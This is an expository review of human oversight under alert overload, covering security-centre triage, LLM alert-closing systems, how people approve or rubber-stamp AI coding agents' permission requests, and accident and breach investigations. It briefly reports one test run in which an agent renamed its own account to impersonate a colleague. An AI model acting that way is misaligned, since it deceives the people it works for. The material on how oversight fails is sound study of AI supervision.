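Analysts often need to know about the business to recognise a benign trigger. One SOC spent time investigating a large flow of data from a customer to another company, then discovered that the customer had just bought that company. Analysts sometimes lacked evidence as well as time, because some customers wouldn't share such details or had classified network diagrams that analysts weren't allowed to see. Commercial tools also often limited the evidence, because they described an alert in one sentence and their detection logic was secret.

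Kokulu and colleagues seem to contradict these complaints. They interviewed eight analysts and ten managers, and 15 of the 18 said false positives weren't a major problem. In Alahmadi's survey, 14 of 20 practitioners agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives. Both results could be accurate, because false positives can be frequent but manageable if staff keep adjusting the rules. The two groups may also have meant different things by "false positive".

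### Where managers and analysts disagree

Kokulu and colleagues compared the problems that managers and analysts reported.

| Problem | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Ineffective performance measures | 50% | 10% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Malfunctioning tools | 38% | 67% |
| Too many false positives | 13% | 20% |

So few people took part that one different answer could move a figure by ten percentage points or more. But the larger gaps fit what the participants said. Managers wanted automation to speed up the response, while one analyst complained that management cared more about automation than about the work, and that quality fell as a result.

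The disagreement between managers and analysts over performance measures matters most for oversight. Managers relied mainly on numbers such as tickets per analyst and average response time. Analysts thought these numbers could make a security operations centre appear to be improving when it wasn't. These measures also give an analyst a reason to close a doubtful ticket quickly.

Some analysts and their managers disagreed about the same software. One analyst found the SOC's automatic reports ambiguous and hard to interpret, while the analyst's manager thought they were perfect. A manager with that view is unlikely to allow analysts extra time to read the reports.

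### Industry surveys and alert logs

Many widely quoted figures on alert volume come from companies that sell security products. Vectra AI, which sells threat detection software, reported in 2023 that SOC teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and that analysts couldn't deal with 67 per cent of them. The figures came from a survey of 2,000 analysts that a market research company ran for Vectra. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a later Vectra survey, in which hundreds of security professionals made similar complaints about false positives.

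For its 2022 Cloud Security Alert Fatigue Report, Orca Security, which sells cloud security software, surveyed more than 800 IT professionals. According to Security Magazine, 79 per cent of them had more than 500 cloud security alerts open each day, and 62 per cent said alert fatigue had contributed to staff turnover. Neither survey took a random sample of SOC staff, and both companies benefit if buyers believe their current tools produce too many alerts.

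Even careful respondents would struggle to count alerts consistently. One might count everything the tools produce, another only the SIEM's combined warnings, and a third only tickets. "Open" alerts may include some that are months old. An "ignored" alert might be one that nobody saw, that a rule suppressed, or that an analyst recognised from its title and closed in a second.

Some respondents in Alahmadi's survey reported more than 100,000 alerts a day at SOCs with fewer than 20 analysts. Even 20 analysts working eight hours each would have less than six seconds per alert. Software must have merged or discarded most of these alerts before anyone saw them, so the figure is a poor measure of the analysts' workload.

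Counts from logs are more reliable than analysts' estimates. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* cites a peer-reviewed study of one large centre's own records, in which 0.01 per cent of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. The study used 115 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 and reports on 227 confirmed attacks over two decades. However, it covered a single supercomputing centre, and the records can't include attacks that nobody discovered.

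### What analysts asked a language model

In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The analysts had volunteered for the pilot and could use the model for work however they liked.

About 31 per cent of the queries asked about computer commands, typically what a command found during an investigation would do. Another 22 per cent asked for help with writing, such as rewording an incident report, and 11 per cent concerned code and scripts. Only about 4 per cent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. Most conversations were short. Among those with more than one query, 57 per cent had just two.

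Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts mostly want help understanding evidence and prefer to make the decision themselves. They recommend that AI tools show log excerpts and explain commands inside the analyst's normal software, without labelling the activity malicious or harmless by default. Because a few analysts asked for verdicts, they also suggest studying tools that adapt to the user.

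The low share of verdict requests is weaker evidence than it seems that analysts judged cases independently. GPT-4 had no access to eSentire's internal systems, and company policy barred analysts from giving it confidential data, so it often couldn't have judged a whole case. It also tended to point out suspicious behaviour when analysts only asked for an explanation, so they could receive something close to a verdict without requesting one.

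Use was uneven too, with one analyst sending about 600 of the queries. The researchers didn't measure whether GPT-4's answers were right or whether it helped analysts make better decisions. CSIRO, the Australian science agency behind the study, plans a follow-up that will use two years of data and analysts' accounts of their experience.

### When AI closes the alert

Newer systems investigate alerts and decide what to do with them. The 2026 survey of alert screening divides this work into four stages: filtering out harmless alerts, ranking the rest, grouping related alerts into incidents, and using language models to help analysts interpret them. It covers 87 core studies, but only a small share tested a system in a working SOC.

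When software filters alerts, analysts also have to check the ones it has closed. Chen, Long and Wang (2026) show in *REFINE* how much can depend on those checks. Their system uses a language model to write its own triage instructions from past alerts and analysts' decisions about them. It accepts new instructions only if they would have made it escalate every past alert that analysts escalated.

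The researchers tested REFINE on four types of alert from a large company's SOC. For each type, it learned from 100 alerts and then judged 150 later ones. The table gives averages over three runs, and its last column is calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Type of alert | Alerts that analysts had escalated | Share of these that REFINE wrongly closed | Share of harmless alerts it closed |
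|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 0% | 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 19% | 76% |
| Password theft | 19 | 0% | 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0% | 98% |

REFINE missed nothing in the past alerts it learned from, but it later closed about 12 of the 60 suspicious-program alerts that needed a person, or about 20 per cent. Rival methods of writing instructions missed between 42 and 51 per cent of those alerts. REFINE closed phishing alerts cautiously, so analysts still had to handle about two-thirds of the harmless ones. It caught all five of the alerts about contact with an attacker's server that needed a person, but a system that wrongly closed one such alert in five would still have about a one in three chance of catching all five.

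Chen and colleagues recommend checking a sample of closed alerts and having the system rewrite its instructions if a check finds a miss. This works well when misses are common. If one closed alert in 1,000 is a real threat, an analyst who checks 100 at random has only about a 10 per cent chance of finding one. At four minutes each, those checks take nearly seven hours.

The percentages in the table are also calculated as if the analysts' decisions were correct. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a working SOC real alerts from that SOC. The employees judged correctly in 83 per cent of cases but could rarely give a correct justification. A system that learns from decisions like these has few sound explanations to learn from, and it can copy the analysts' mistakes and still get a perfect score.

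### Reading the machine's reasoning

Wei and colleagues built CORTEX, a system that writes a report on each alert. One program chooses which checks to run, others collect the evidence, and another writes up the verdict. A full ticket takes about two and a half minutes, within the target of roughly three. CORTEX has a "benign positive" category for suspicious but expected behaviour, which separates these alerts from those caused by faulty detection. Wei and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 14.2 per cent, compared with 24.9 per cent for a single model using the same tools. They don't give a separate rate for missed attacks.

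An analyst who receives such a report has to judge its argument as well as the alert. If the London–Singapore report concludes that the employee was using a VPN, the analyst can confirm that quickly. An omission is harder to notice, as with AI-written patient summaries. For example, the system may never have checked the downloaded files.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners at 17 organisations about language models. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees said the company already used one to triage alerts about impossible travel (logins from places too far apart for the time between them). Most participants wanted a person to verify the output before it took effect, but a few admitted they didn't always check it. One manager expected people to skip one review because the tool had been working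 well, then skip others "again and again" until the model was making more of the decisions without anyone noticing.

Participants generally rated over-reliance as the most serious of the five risks the researchers asked about, mainly because it could lead them to miss attacks. Many wanted the model to show its reasoning and sources. Others doubted this would help, since a model can give a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. Some argued that only experts can reliably spot such errors, although junior analysts are often expected to benefit most from the tools.

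A majority wanted models to err towards raising too many alerts. That is sensible for any single alert, because a false positive wastes minutes and a missed attack can do far more harm. Across thousands of alerts, however, the false positives would bring back the backlog that the AI was supposed to reduce.

### Why missed attacks are seldom counted

Interviews can explain why an analyst skips a check, but they can't show how often analysts close alerts about real attacks, because the analysts don't know. The people interviewed may also not be typical analysts. Kokulu and colleagues invited 57 people and interviewed 18, and Alahmadi and colleagues reached analysts through senior staff. Thurner and colleagues accepted only people who had used language models, some of whom may have exaggerated how carefully they checked the output.

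SOCs' own figures also leave out missed attacks. Managers in Kokulu's study listed more than a dozen performance measures, including the number of known attacks prevented, but none for attacks missed. A missed attack usually enters the records only if someone discovers the damage and traces it to an alert, as happened after the 2013 theft of card data from the retailer Target.

A security operations centre can count missed attacks sooner by having its own testers (a red team) stage attacks without warning the analysts. Because the testers know how many attacks they launched, they can calculate what share set off no alert and what share set off an alert that someone closed. A better detector might catch the attacks that set off no alert, but the closed alerts call for changes to triage. The results cover only the kinds of attack the testers thought to try.

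## Approving the actions of AI agents

Many AI agents stop and ask permission before they run a command, spend money or change a file. Their users therefore often have to judge an action in advance, whereas an analyst in a security operations centre usually judges something that has already happened. People approve nearly all of these requests, perhaps because most are harmless or because people have stopped reading them. In two tests that included known bad requests, people approved many of the bad ones.

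### How an approval request works

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a fault in a shop's payment page. The agent reads the code, proposes an edit and waits. Once the programmer approves the edit, the agent asks to run the tests, then to install a missing software package, then to run the tests again. No action takes effect until the programmer approves it, so the programmer is a human in the loop.

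Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally asked for approval before every file change and every command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls this a safe default but says it meant users couldn't start a large task and walk away. OpenAI's agent, Codex, works in a *sandbox*, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands without asking. It asks before doing something outside the sandbox, such as connecting to the internet. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, the user can then approve only that action or all actions of that type for the rest of the session.

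Long tasks still produce many approval requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 Codex actions at OpenAI. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Answering 720 requests takes two hours at ten seconds each, or 12 hours at a minute each. OpenAI and Anthropic now both offer an automated reviewer that answers most requests on the user's behalf, and Anthropic's has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans since August 2026.

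An approval request may contain little information about the action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most agents in use show the command on a single line, while some ask only "Allow this action?" A command that looks routine can also do almost anything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which runs whatever code is in setup.py. User review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports that the paper analysed. In 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

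A reviewer who understands a request can still miss an error from an earlier step. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. The original error typically entered 18 per cent of the way through, long before the failure became visible. In another run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. A reviewer approving one of those later turns would have seen only an agent waiting for a reply.

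In 72 per cent of the failed runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, so a person who read the whole record might have noticed the error. These were test tasks, though, and a language model did the analysis. Some agents ask the user to approve a whole plan in advance, which makes it easier to spot a bad plan but not a mistake in carrying out a good one.

### What the usage figures show

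Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission requests but reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people examine plans more closely. But users might also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they seldom have a reason to refuse a request to run a routine test.

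Many users have reduced the number of approval requests they receive. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without approval. Some of these rules covered every command that starts with "python", which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the requests that people still receive, and excludes the users who found them most annoying.

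The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic data from February 2026 on how approval habits change with experience. New users let Claude Code run throughout without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with more than 40 per cent for users with roughly 750 sessions of experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

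Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step beforehand, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They move from being in the loop to being on the loop. Anthropic also notes that some of the change may come from users adjusting the default settings to suit themselves (reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026). The comparison has another weakness if it uses different people at each level of experience, because those who persist for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start.

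How often users interrupt an agent doesn't show how many errors they catch. A user may interrupt to add a forgotten detail, or fail to interrupt because they are in a meeting. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. They found that the developers rarely watched agents at work and mostly reviewed the finished code. When developers did suspect trouble during a run, it was often because the agent was taking unusually long.

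### Careful review or clicking without reading

A careful reviewer should approve nearly everything if nearly everything is harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer assesses every request it receives and still approves about 99 per cent. In the breakdown by Trębacz and colleagues, it allowed 713 of the 720 requests.

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses 18 of these and 12 harmless ones, and so approves 97 per cent of all requests. A second reviewer refuses 30 requests at random without reading any. This reviewer also approves 97 per cent, but on average stops fewer than one harmful request. Researchers can tell the two reviewers apart only if they know which requests are harmful and count refusals of harmful and harmless requests separately.

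Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid testers on a coding task. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of an approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This is strong evidence that a person can approve an obviously dangerous command without taking it in. The rate may be lower than in ordinary work, because the testers weren't using their own computers or code and had nothing to lose. The decline within sessions is harder to interpret. If people who clicked quickly got through more requests, they would make up a larger share of those tested late in a session, even if nobody became less careful. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, which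 it used to support the switch to automated review.

People did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), where 113 participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them. Some participants approved or blocked each action separately. Yan's figures imply that they blocked about 60 per cent of the unrequested actions, while the necessary ones mostly went ahead, so they were clearly not clicking at random.

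Another group could set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions until later. They then blocked only about 40 per cent of the unrequested actions, and most of the rest went ahead because participants approved them. The groups differed in several ways, so it isn't clear why the rules made things worse. Participants may also have approved some unrequested actions because they thought them useful.

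The gap between Yan's participants and Anthropic's testers fits the low-prevalence effect, in which people miss more targets when targets are rare. More than a third of the actions Yan's participants saw were out of bounds, while Anthropic's testers saw only one such request in a whole session. But the tasks and the people also differed. A better test would hide occasional harmless imitations of dangerous requests in people's normal work, as the breast-screening study did with images of cancer.

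Users' own accounts suggest that careful and cursory approval are both common. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skimmed them, and 21 per cent said they approved by default; respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time, although 77 per cent said they checked more closely when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges.

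Time pressure also affected review. One developer described having three hours to deliver something and deciding "I'm not going to read anything". The queueing model of a rational reviewer predicts this behavior when the penalty for delay rises. Salerno and colleagues warn developers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since users may approve out of fatigue rather than satisfaction.

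### How far deployed agents run on their own

Most agents in business use seem to work in short stretches. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents and analysed 86 systems in use or in a pilot. Sixty respondents reported how many steps their agents took before a person intervened. The number was at most ten in 68 per cent of their systems and fewer than five in 47 per cent.

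The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which used a workflow that developers had laid out in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals always checks the patient's coverage, then medical necessity, then possible risks. Teams restricted agents this way because they found the agents unreliable. One team had an agent suggest repairs to computer systems and left engineers to carry them out.

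Frequent stops limit how far an error can spread, but they require more reviews. A 40-step task needs eight stops if the agent pauses every five steps and four if it pauses every ten. The survey doesn't show what people did at each stop, and "intervention" could cover anything from a thorough check to typing the next instruction.

Pan and colleagues surveyed people who build agents rather than people who review them, and found many respondents through their networks and events. They collected the answers between July and October 2025, and agents can now work alone for much longer. The researchers advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

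### Three months of checking an AI tutor

For many systems, people review the AI's work afterwards instead of approving each action. Faas and colleagues followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who did this for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and the tutors read anonymised records of the chats. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week, noting where the assistant should have behaved differently.

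The tutors found the workload manageable, but they called the task "boring" and "tiring". After six weeks, most couldn't tell whether their comments had changed anything, and the course team had in fact not yet used them. One tutor said the work was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because tutors were there to help students. The tutors mentioned the task less and less in the weekly staff meetings as the course went on.

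From week nine, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review;
- a button to save a conversation for later;
- an inbox with feedback on the tutors' comments;
- a page for sharing interesting chats with other tutors;
- a way to send messages to students;
- a one-off revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' comments, which told it to explain less and give less revealing hints.

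The tutors liked the filter and the sharing page best. Seven of the eight gave higher ratings for how competent they felt at the task, and the eighth gave the same rating. Other ratings did not improve. Nearly all rated their sense of connection to other people the same or lower, perhaps because the sharing page made them notice what was missing. They remained unsure whether their comments mattered.

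One tutor objected to something in one chat and then took the opposite view in another. The tutors asked for a common standard for what counted as a mistake. Better screens couldn't provide one, so it would have had to come from the people in charge of the course.

The study can't show how large these effects are, because it had eight tutors, no comparison group and only about three weeks of the new design. The end of term may also have affected the ratings. The researchers studied how the work felt, not whether tutors found more of the assistant's errors. The filter could have made tutors miss more errors, since they used it to pick the most interesting chats and may have left faults in dull ones unread. Still, the study shows that oversight can become a chore even when the workload is light, so giving each person fewer cases wouldn't solve every problem.

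### Differences from hospitals, control rooms and security centres

Controllers, doctors and nurses have to qualify for their jobs, but a person can start approving an agent's actions on the day they install it. Many of the people who do this are skilled programmers, but being able to write code doesn't mean they know what an agent may do. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 73 per cent of respondents believed they fully understood their agents' behaviour, while 63 per cent sometimes doubted that the agents were doing what they claimed.

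Usually, nobody limits how much the user of an AI agent has to check. Air traffic managers can hold aircraft on the ground when a sector is full, and a security team can pass difficult cases to a second tier, but a programmer can start three more agents without asking anyone. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate overseers and teach them to recognise fatigue, but the user of an agent often has no colleague to take over. Corrections also add to the load, because an agent that fixes one fault may change other parts of the code. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review everything again after each fix.

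Agent users have one advantage over air traffic controllers, because an agent that asks permission will wait for an answer, unlike an aircraft. But the wait delays the user's own task, so the pressure to approve comes partly from the user's own goals.

How soon people learn of a missed error depends on the task. If an agent breaks a program, a test may fail within seconds, whereas a security analyst usually learns of a missed attack much later. However, some of the developers in the interviews treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, though tests detect only the faults they were written to detect. Outside programming, feedback can be much slower. The team behind the insurance agent learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

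## What accident and breach investigations found

After a disaster, investigators can use recordings and logs to work out which warnings people received and how they responded. Four well-documented cases went wrong in different ways. In a hospital, and perhaps at a retailer, staff passed over a serious warning after seeing many unimportant ones. Near Washington, an overloaded controller got a warning 26 seconds before two aircraft collided. At LaGuardia Airport in New York, the control tower's warning system gave no alert. Each of these people had the job of catching a mistake in time, though none was checking an AI system's output.

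### The Washington collision

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last minutes from radar data and recordings. Its report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), describes a tower controller who was doing two jobs, directing both planes and helicopters. The plane pilots and helicopter pilots could hear him but not each other, because they used separate radio frequencies.

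| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 min 20 s | To make room for departures, the controller clears the airliner to land on a different runway, whose approach path crosses the helicopter's route. |
| 1 min 57 s | He tells the helicopter about the airliner. The instructor pilot replies that he can see it and asks to keep clear of it by eye. The controller agrees. |
| About 1 min 30 s | The controller now has 12 aircraft, seven planes and five helicopters. |
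| 26 s | A conflict alert starts. |
| 20 s | The controller asks whether the helicopter has the airliner in sight. |
| 17 s | He tells it to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter presses a microphone button and blocks the words. |
| 15 s | The instructor again says he can see the aircraft, and the controller again agrees. |
| 5 s | Another airliner calls the tower for the third time. The controller is talking to it when the collision happens. |

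In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, NTSB chair Homendy gave Congress the agency's analysis of the controller's workload. The controller handled between 7 and 12 aircraft in the 20 minutes before the collision. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots exchanged 29 transmissions, and he spent 72 seconds speaking or listening on the radio. He had also meant to warn the airliner's crew about the helicopter, but he turned to other tasks and still hadn't warned them when the alert started. This resembles the unfinished intentions in the interruption experiments, although he also believed that the airliner would land before the helicopter reached its path.

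The tower had enough staff to split the two jobs, since three qualified controllers and a trainee were on a break outside the control room. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier and had thought about asking for a split, but then a helicopter left his airspace. The supervisor, who could have ordered a split, later said there had been only one helicopter at a time. He had been in the role for more than two hours, because the rules on breaks don't cover supervisors, and the agency concluded that he was probably less alert as a result. Nobody had measured his alertness, so the agency inferred this from his hours and what he missed.

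An assistant controller was also supposed to watch for conflicts and point them out, but she was writing down what the helicopters were doing when she heard the alert. According to Homendy's analysis, she should have left the notes until traffic eased. The analysis is less definite about whether splitting the jobs would have helped, finding only that the helicopter "might have received a more timely and effective traffic advisory".

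Expectations made the conflict harder for the controller and the helicopter crew to notice. The controller had heard a pilot promise to keep clear of the airliner, and such promises had nearly always worked. Poor radio reception in the helicopter had cut the word "circling" from the controller's first message, so the crew missed a clue that the airliner would approach from an unusual direction. Five planes were coming in from the south in the dark, and the instructor probably picked out the wrong one. Six seconds before the collision, he told the pilot to move left, apparently to avoid planes on the usual approach, but the airliner was coming from the left.

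### What the conflict alert could have done

The tower's conflict-alert software uses three methods to detect conflicts, but the controller gets the same sound and flashing letters whichever method triggers the alert and however serious the danger. Controllers told investigators that alerts were common and often concerned aircraft that were not in conflict. In the half-hour before the collision, an alert was audible in the background of 18 of the controller's transmissions. The NTSB cited the high estimate of unnecessary alerts in the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues, and warned that so many could desensitise controllers.

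The record of this accident contains little direct evidence for that warning. The controller contacted the helicopter about six seconds after the alert began, and he spent part of that time finishing an exchange with another pilot. He later recalled spotting the conflict during his own scan. An alert that showed how serious the danger was might have saved a second or two, but it might have helped more by changing what he did next.

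The controller asked the helicopter crew a question when the rules called for a *safety alert*, a formal warning that gives the other aircraft's position and, if possible, tells the pilot how to avoid it. Homendy's analysis suggests that the question took less thought when he had little mental capacity to spare. It finds that a standard safety alert to either crew could have let them avoid the collision. Soper (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the same board, says only that an alert "may have" let them avoid it.

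Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that a response needs at least 20 seconds to take effect. On that estimate, the controller had six seconds to notice the alert, understand it and choose what to do, and he used all six. Noticing a problem without an alert can take far longer. In a 2021 study by Crutchfield and colleagues, which the NTSB cited, expert tower controllers took between 14 and 204 seconds on average to detect abnormal events, depending on the event.

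A lighter workload would also have left the underlying danger in place. The first cause the NTSB listed was the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route so close to a runway's approach path. A helicopter at the route's maximum height could pass about 75 feet below a landing plane. The NTSB also listed the controllers' workload and loss of situation awareness as causes.

### The LaGuardia collision

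On 22 March 2026, a regional jet landing at LaGuardia at 11.37 pm hit a fire truck that was crossing the runway, killing both pilots. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* (2026) sets out the facts but doesn't give a cause.

Two controllers were in the tower, the normal number for that shift. One handled the runways and the aircraft near the airport, and the other directed ground traffic and was in charge of the shift. Then an airliner that had twice abandoned its take-off declared an emergency. While the second controller arranged the response, the first took over the radio for both jobs. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *LaGuardia firefighter heard 'stop, stop, stop' before deadly crash but didn't know* (2026) reports that delays had also pushed traffic after 10 pm to more than double the scheduled amount.

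Seven emergency vehicles had to cross the runway to reach the airliner. The controller cleared them to cross two minutes after he had cleared the arriving jet to land, when the jet was about 130 feet above the ground. About eight seconds later, he gave an instruction to another aircraft and immediately told the leading truck to stop, but it kept accelerating. A firefighter on board heard "stop stop stop" but didn't know who it was for. He understood when the controller named his truck, then noticed they were already on the runway. The collision came about 20 seconds after the clearance to cross.

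LaGuardia has a system that tracks aircraft and vehicles on the ground and is supposed to alert controllers to a possible collision. It works best when a vehicle carries a *transponder*, which sends a signal identifying it. None of the seven vehicles had one. They were waiting close together, so their radar echoes kept merging and separating, and the tower's display showed two objects instead of seven. The system couldn't track the truck reliably, so it predicted no conflict and raised no alert. The lack of an alert didn't mean that the runway was clear, but nothing published so far shows that the controller relied on it.

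The same system also controls red lights that warn drivers not to enter a runway. The lights depend only on the position of the aircraft, which the system was tracking well. They came on 13 seconds before the controller cleared the truck to cross and stayed on until about three seconds before the collision. The people in the truck were therefore given permission to cross while the lights in front of them were correctly warning them not to.

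Since the preliminary report, ABC7 New York's *2 air traffic controllers left early on night of deadly LaGuardia plane* (2026) has reported that the FAA determined two controllers had left work an hour early that night. ABC News' *FAA looking to fire LaGuardia air traffic controllers after deadly March collision* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said the agency wanted to dismiss them. Their union said it was discussing the allegations with the FAA. It isn't clear whether either would still have been on duty at 11.37 pm, or would have taken over one of the radio frequencies.

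Investigators also haven't yet established why the controller cleared the truck, how much the second emergency contributed, why the truck passed the red lights, or whether a working alert would have come early enough to help. In late August, ABC News reported that the final report was 12 to 24 months away.

### A 39-fold overdose

In July 2013, a 16-year-old boy at a children's hospital in San Francisco took 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. He had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, which runs the hospital, reconstructed the case in his 2015 book *The Digital Doctor*.

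1. The boy usually took one 160-milligram tablet twice a day. Because he weighed less than 40 kilograms, the hospital required doctors to order the drug by body weight, and the software worked out a dose of 193 milligrams.
2. No tablet matched that dose, so a pharmacist asked the doctor to reorder 160 milligrams.
3. The doctor typed "160" without noticing that the software was still set to milligrams per kilogram. For a boy of 38.6 kilograms, that came to more than 6,000 milligrams.
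4. An overdose alert appeared, and the doctor dismissed it.
5. The pharmacist also received an alert and approved the order.
6. A robot packed the tablets.
7. The nurse thought the number of tablets was strange. She scanned the barcodes, and the scanner confirmed that the tablets matched the order.

Doctors at the hospital received about 17,000 medication alerts a month, and pharmacists received alerts on nearly half of some 350,000 monthly orders. Wachter points out that the alert for a 39-fold overdose looked much like one for a dose slightly above the limit. Both the doctor and the pharmacist overrode it, as hospital staff do with many drug alerts.

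Alert fatigue is a good explanation for those two steps, but not for what the nurse did. She noticed that something was wrong, then trusted the scanner, which could confirm only that the tablets matched the incorrect order. Divided attention may also have played a part, since the pharmacist was working amid interruptions and the nurse was working outside her usual ward.

The hospital had several checks, but they weren't independent. The pharmacist could assume the doctor had meant the dose, and the nurse could assume both of them had checked it.

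### The Target breach

In November 2013, intruders entered the network of the US retailer Target with a login stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed software on the tills to copy customers' card details. In March 2014, *Bloomberg Businessweek* and the staff of a US Senate committee published accounts of the warnings Target had received.

On 30 November, a detection tool from the security company FireEye raised an alert about software the intruders had installed to move the stolen data out. Analysts in Bangalore saw the alert and passed it to Target's security operations centre in Minneapolis. The tool raised more alerts on 2 December, the day the intruders began moving the data out. Target's antivirus software had also flagged suspicious activity on the same server. Nobody removed the intruders' software until 15 December, three days after the US Department of Justice told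 Target about the breach. By then the intruders had taken about 40 million card numbers.

The FireEye tool could delete malware automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off. Security teams often do this so that a person makes the final decision, because automatic deletion could disable a legitimate program. With the function off, stopping the attack depended on someone acting on the alert.

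Target later said that its team evaluated the activity and decided that it didn't need immediate follow-up. It's unclear why. The tool rated the alerts near the top of its severity scale but gave them a generic name, "malware.binary". Outside experts told Reuters that large companies get too many alerts to respond to them all. That makes overload plausible, but neither account shows how many other alerts the team received that day or what the analysts thought these alerts meant. The case suggests that a high severity rating won't always get a warning the attention it needs.

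### How the four failures differ

| Case | Warning | Response | Explanation with the most support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Conflict alert 26 seconds before the collision | The controller questioned the helicopter crew but gave no safety alert | Divided attention and a late alert |
| LaGuardia | No alert in the tower; red lights at the runway | The controller noticed the conflict; the truck kept moving | A missing alert, and probably divided attention |
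| Overdose | Alerts to the doctor and the pharmacist | Both overrode them | Too many similar alerts |
| Target | Several alerts over three days | Staff passed on the first but didn't stop the attack | Possibly too many alerts |

Fewer alerts might have helped the doctor and the pharmacist, but the LaGuardia controller needed an additional alert. In Washington, removing unnecessary alerts would not have made the important one come earlier. The critics' description of a reviewer overwhelmed by alerts therefore fits the overdose well and the Target breach fairly well. The two collisions fit the broader argument that a person doing several jobs can't give full attention to each.

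### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call *hindsight bias*. In 1975, Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events and told some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, and were largely unaware that knowing it had influenced them.

Knowing the outcome also affects judgements about whether someone acted well. In 1991, Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases. Each case had two versions, identical except that the patient's injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. When the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings of appropriate care fell by 31 percentage points.

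Hindsight can also mislead anyone who reads about these four cases. The 30 November alert looks decisive to a reader who knows about the 40 million card numbers, but Target's analysts had to judge it without that knowledge. In Washington, the last conflict alert stands out from the others in that half-hour only in hindsight. A fairer test would be to show experienced analysts or controllers the whole stream of alerts, without telling them the outcome, and record which ones they acted on.

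### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

An investigation of a single disaster seldom provides enough information to calculate a failure rate, which requires both the number of failures and the number of occasions on which a failure could have happened. If the San Francisco hospital's software flagged 100 dangerous overdoses in a year and staff stopped 99, they missed 1 per cent. If it flagged two and staff stopped one, they missed half. Wachter's account of one overdose is consistent with either rate. The total number of alerts can't be used to calculate the rate, because most alerts didn't concern a dangerous overdose.

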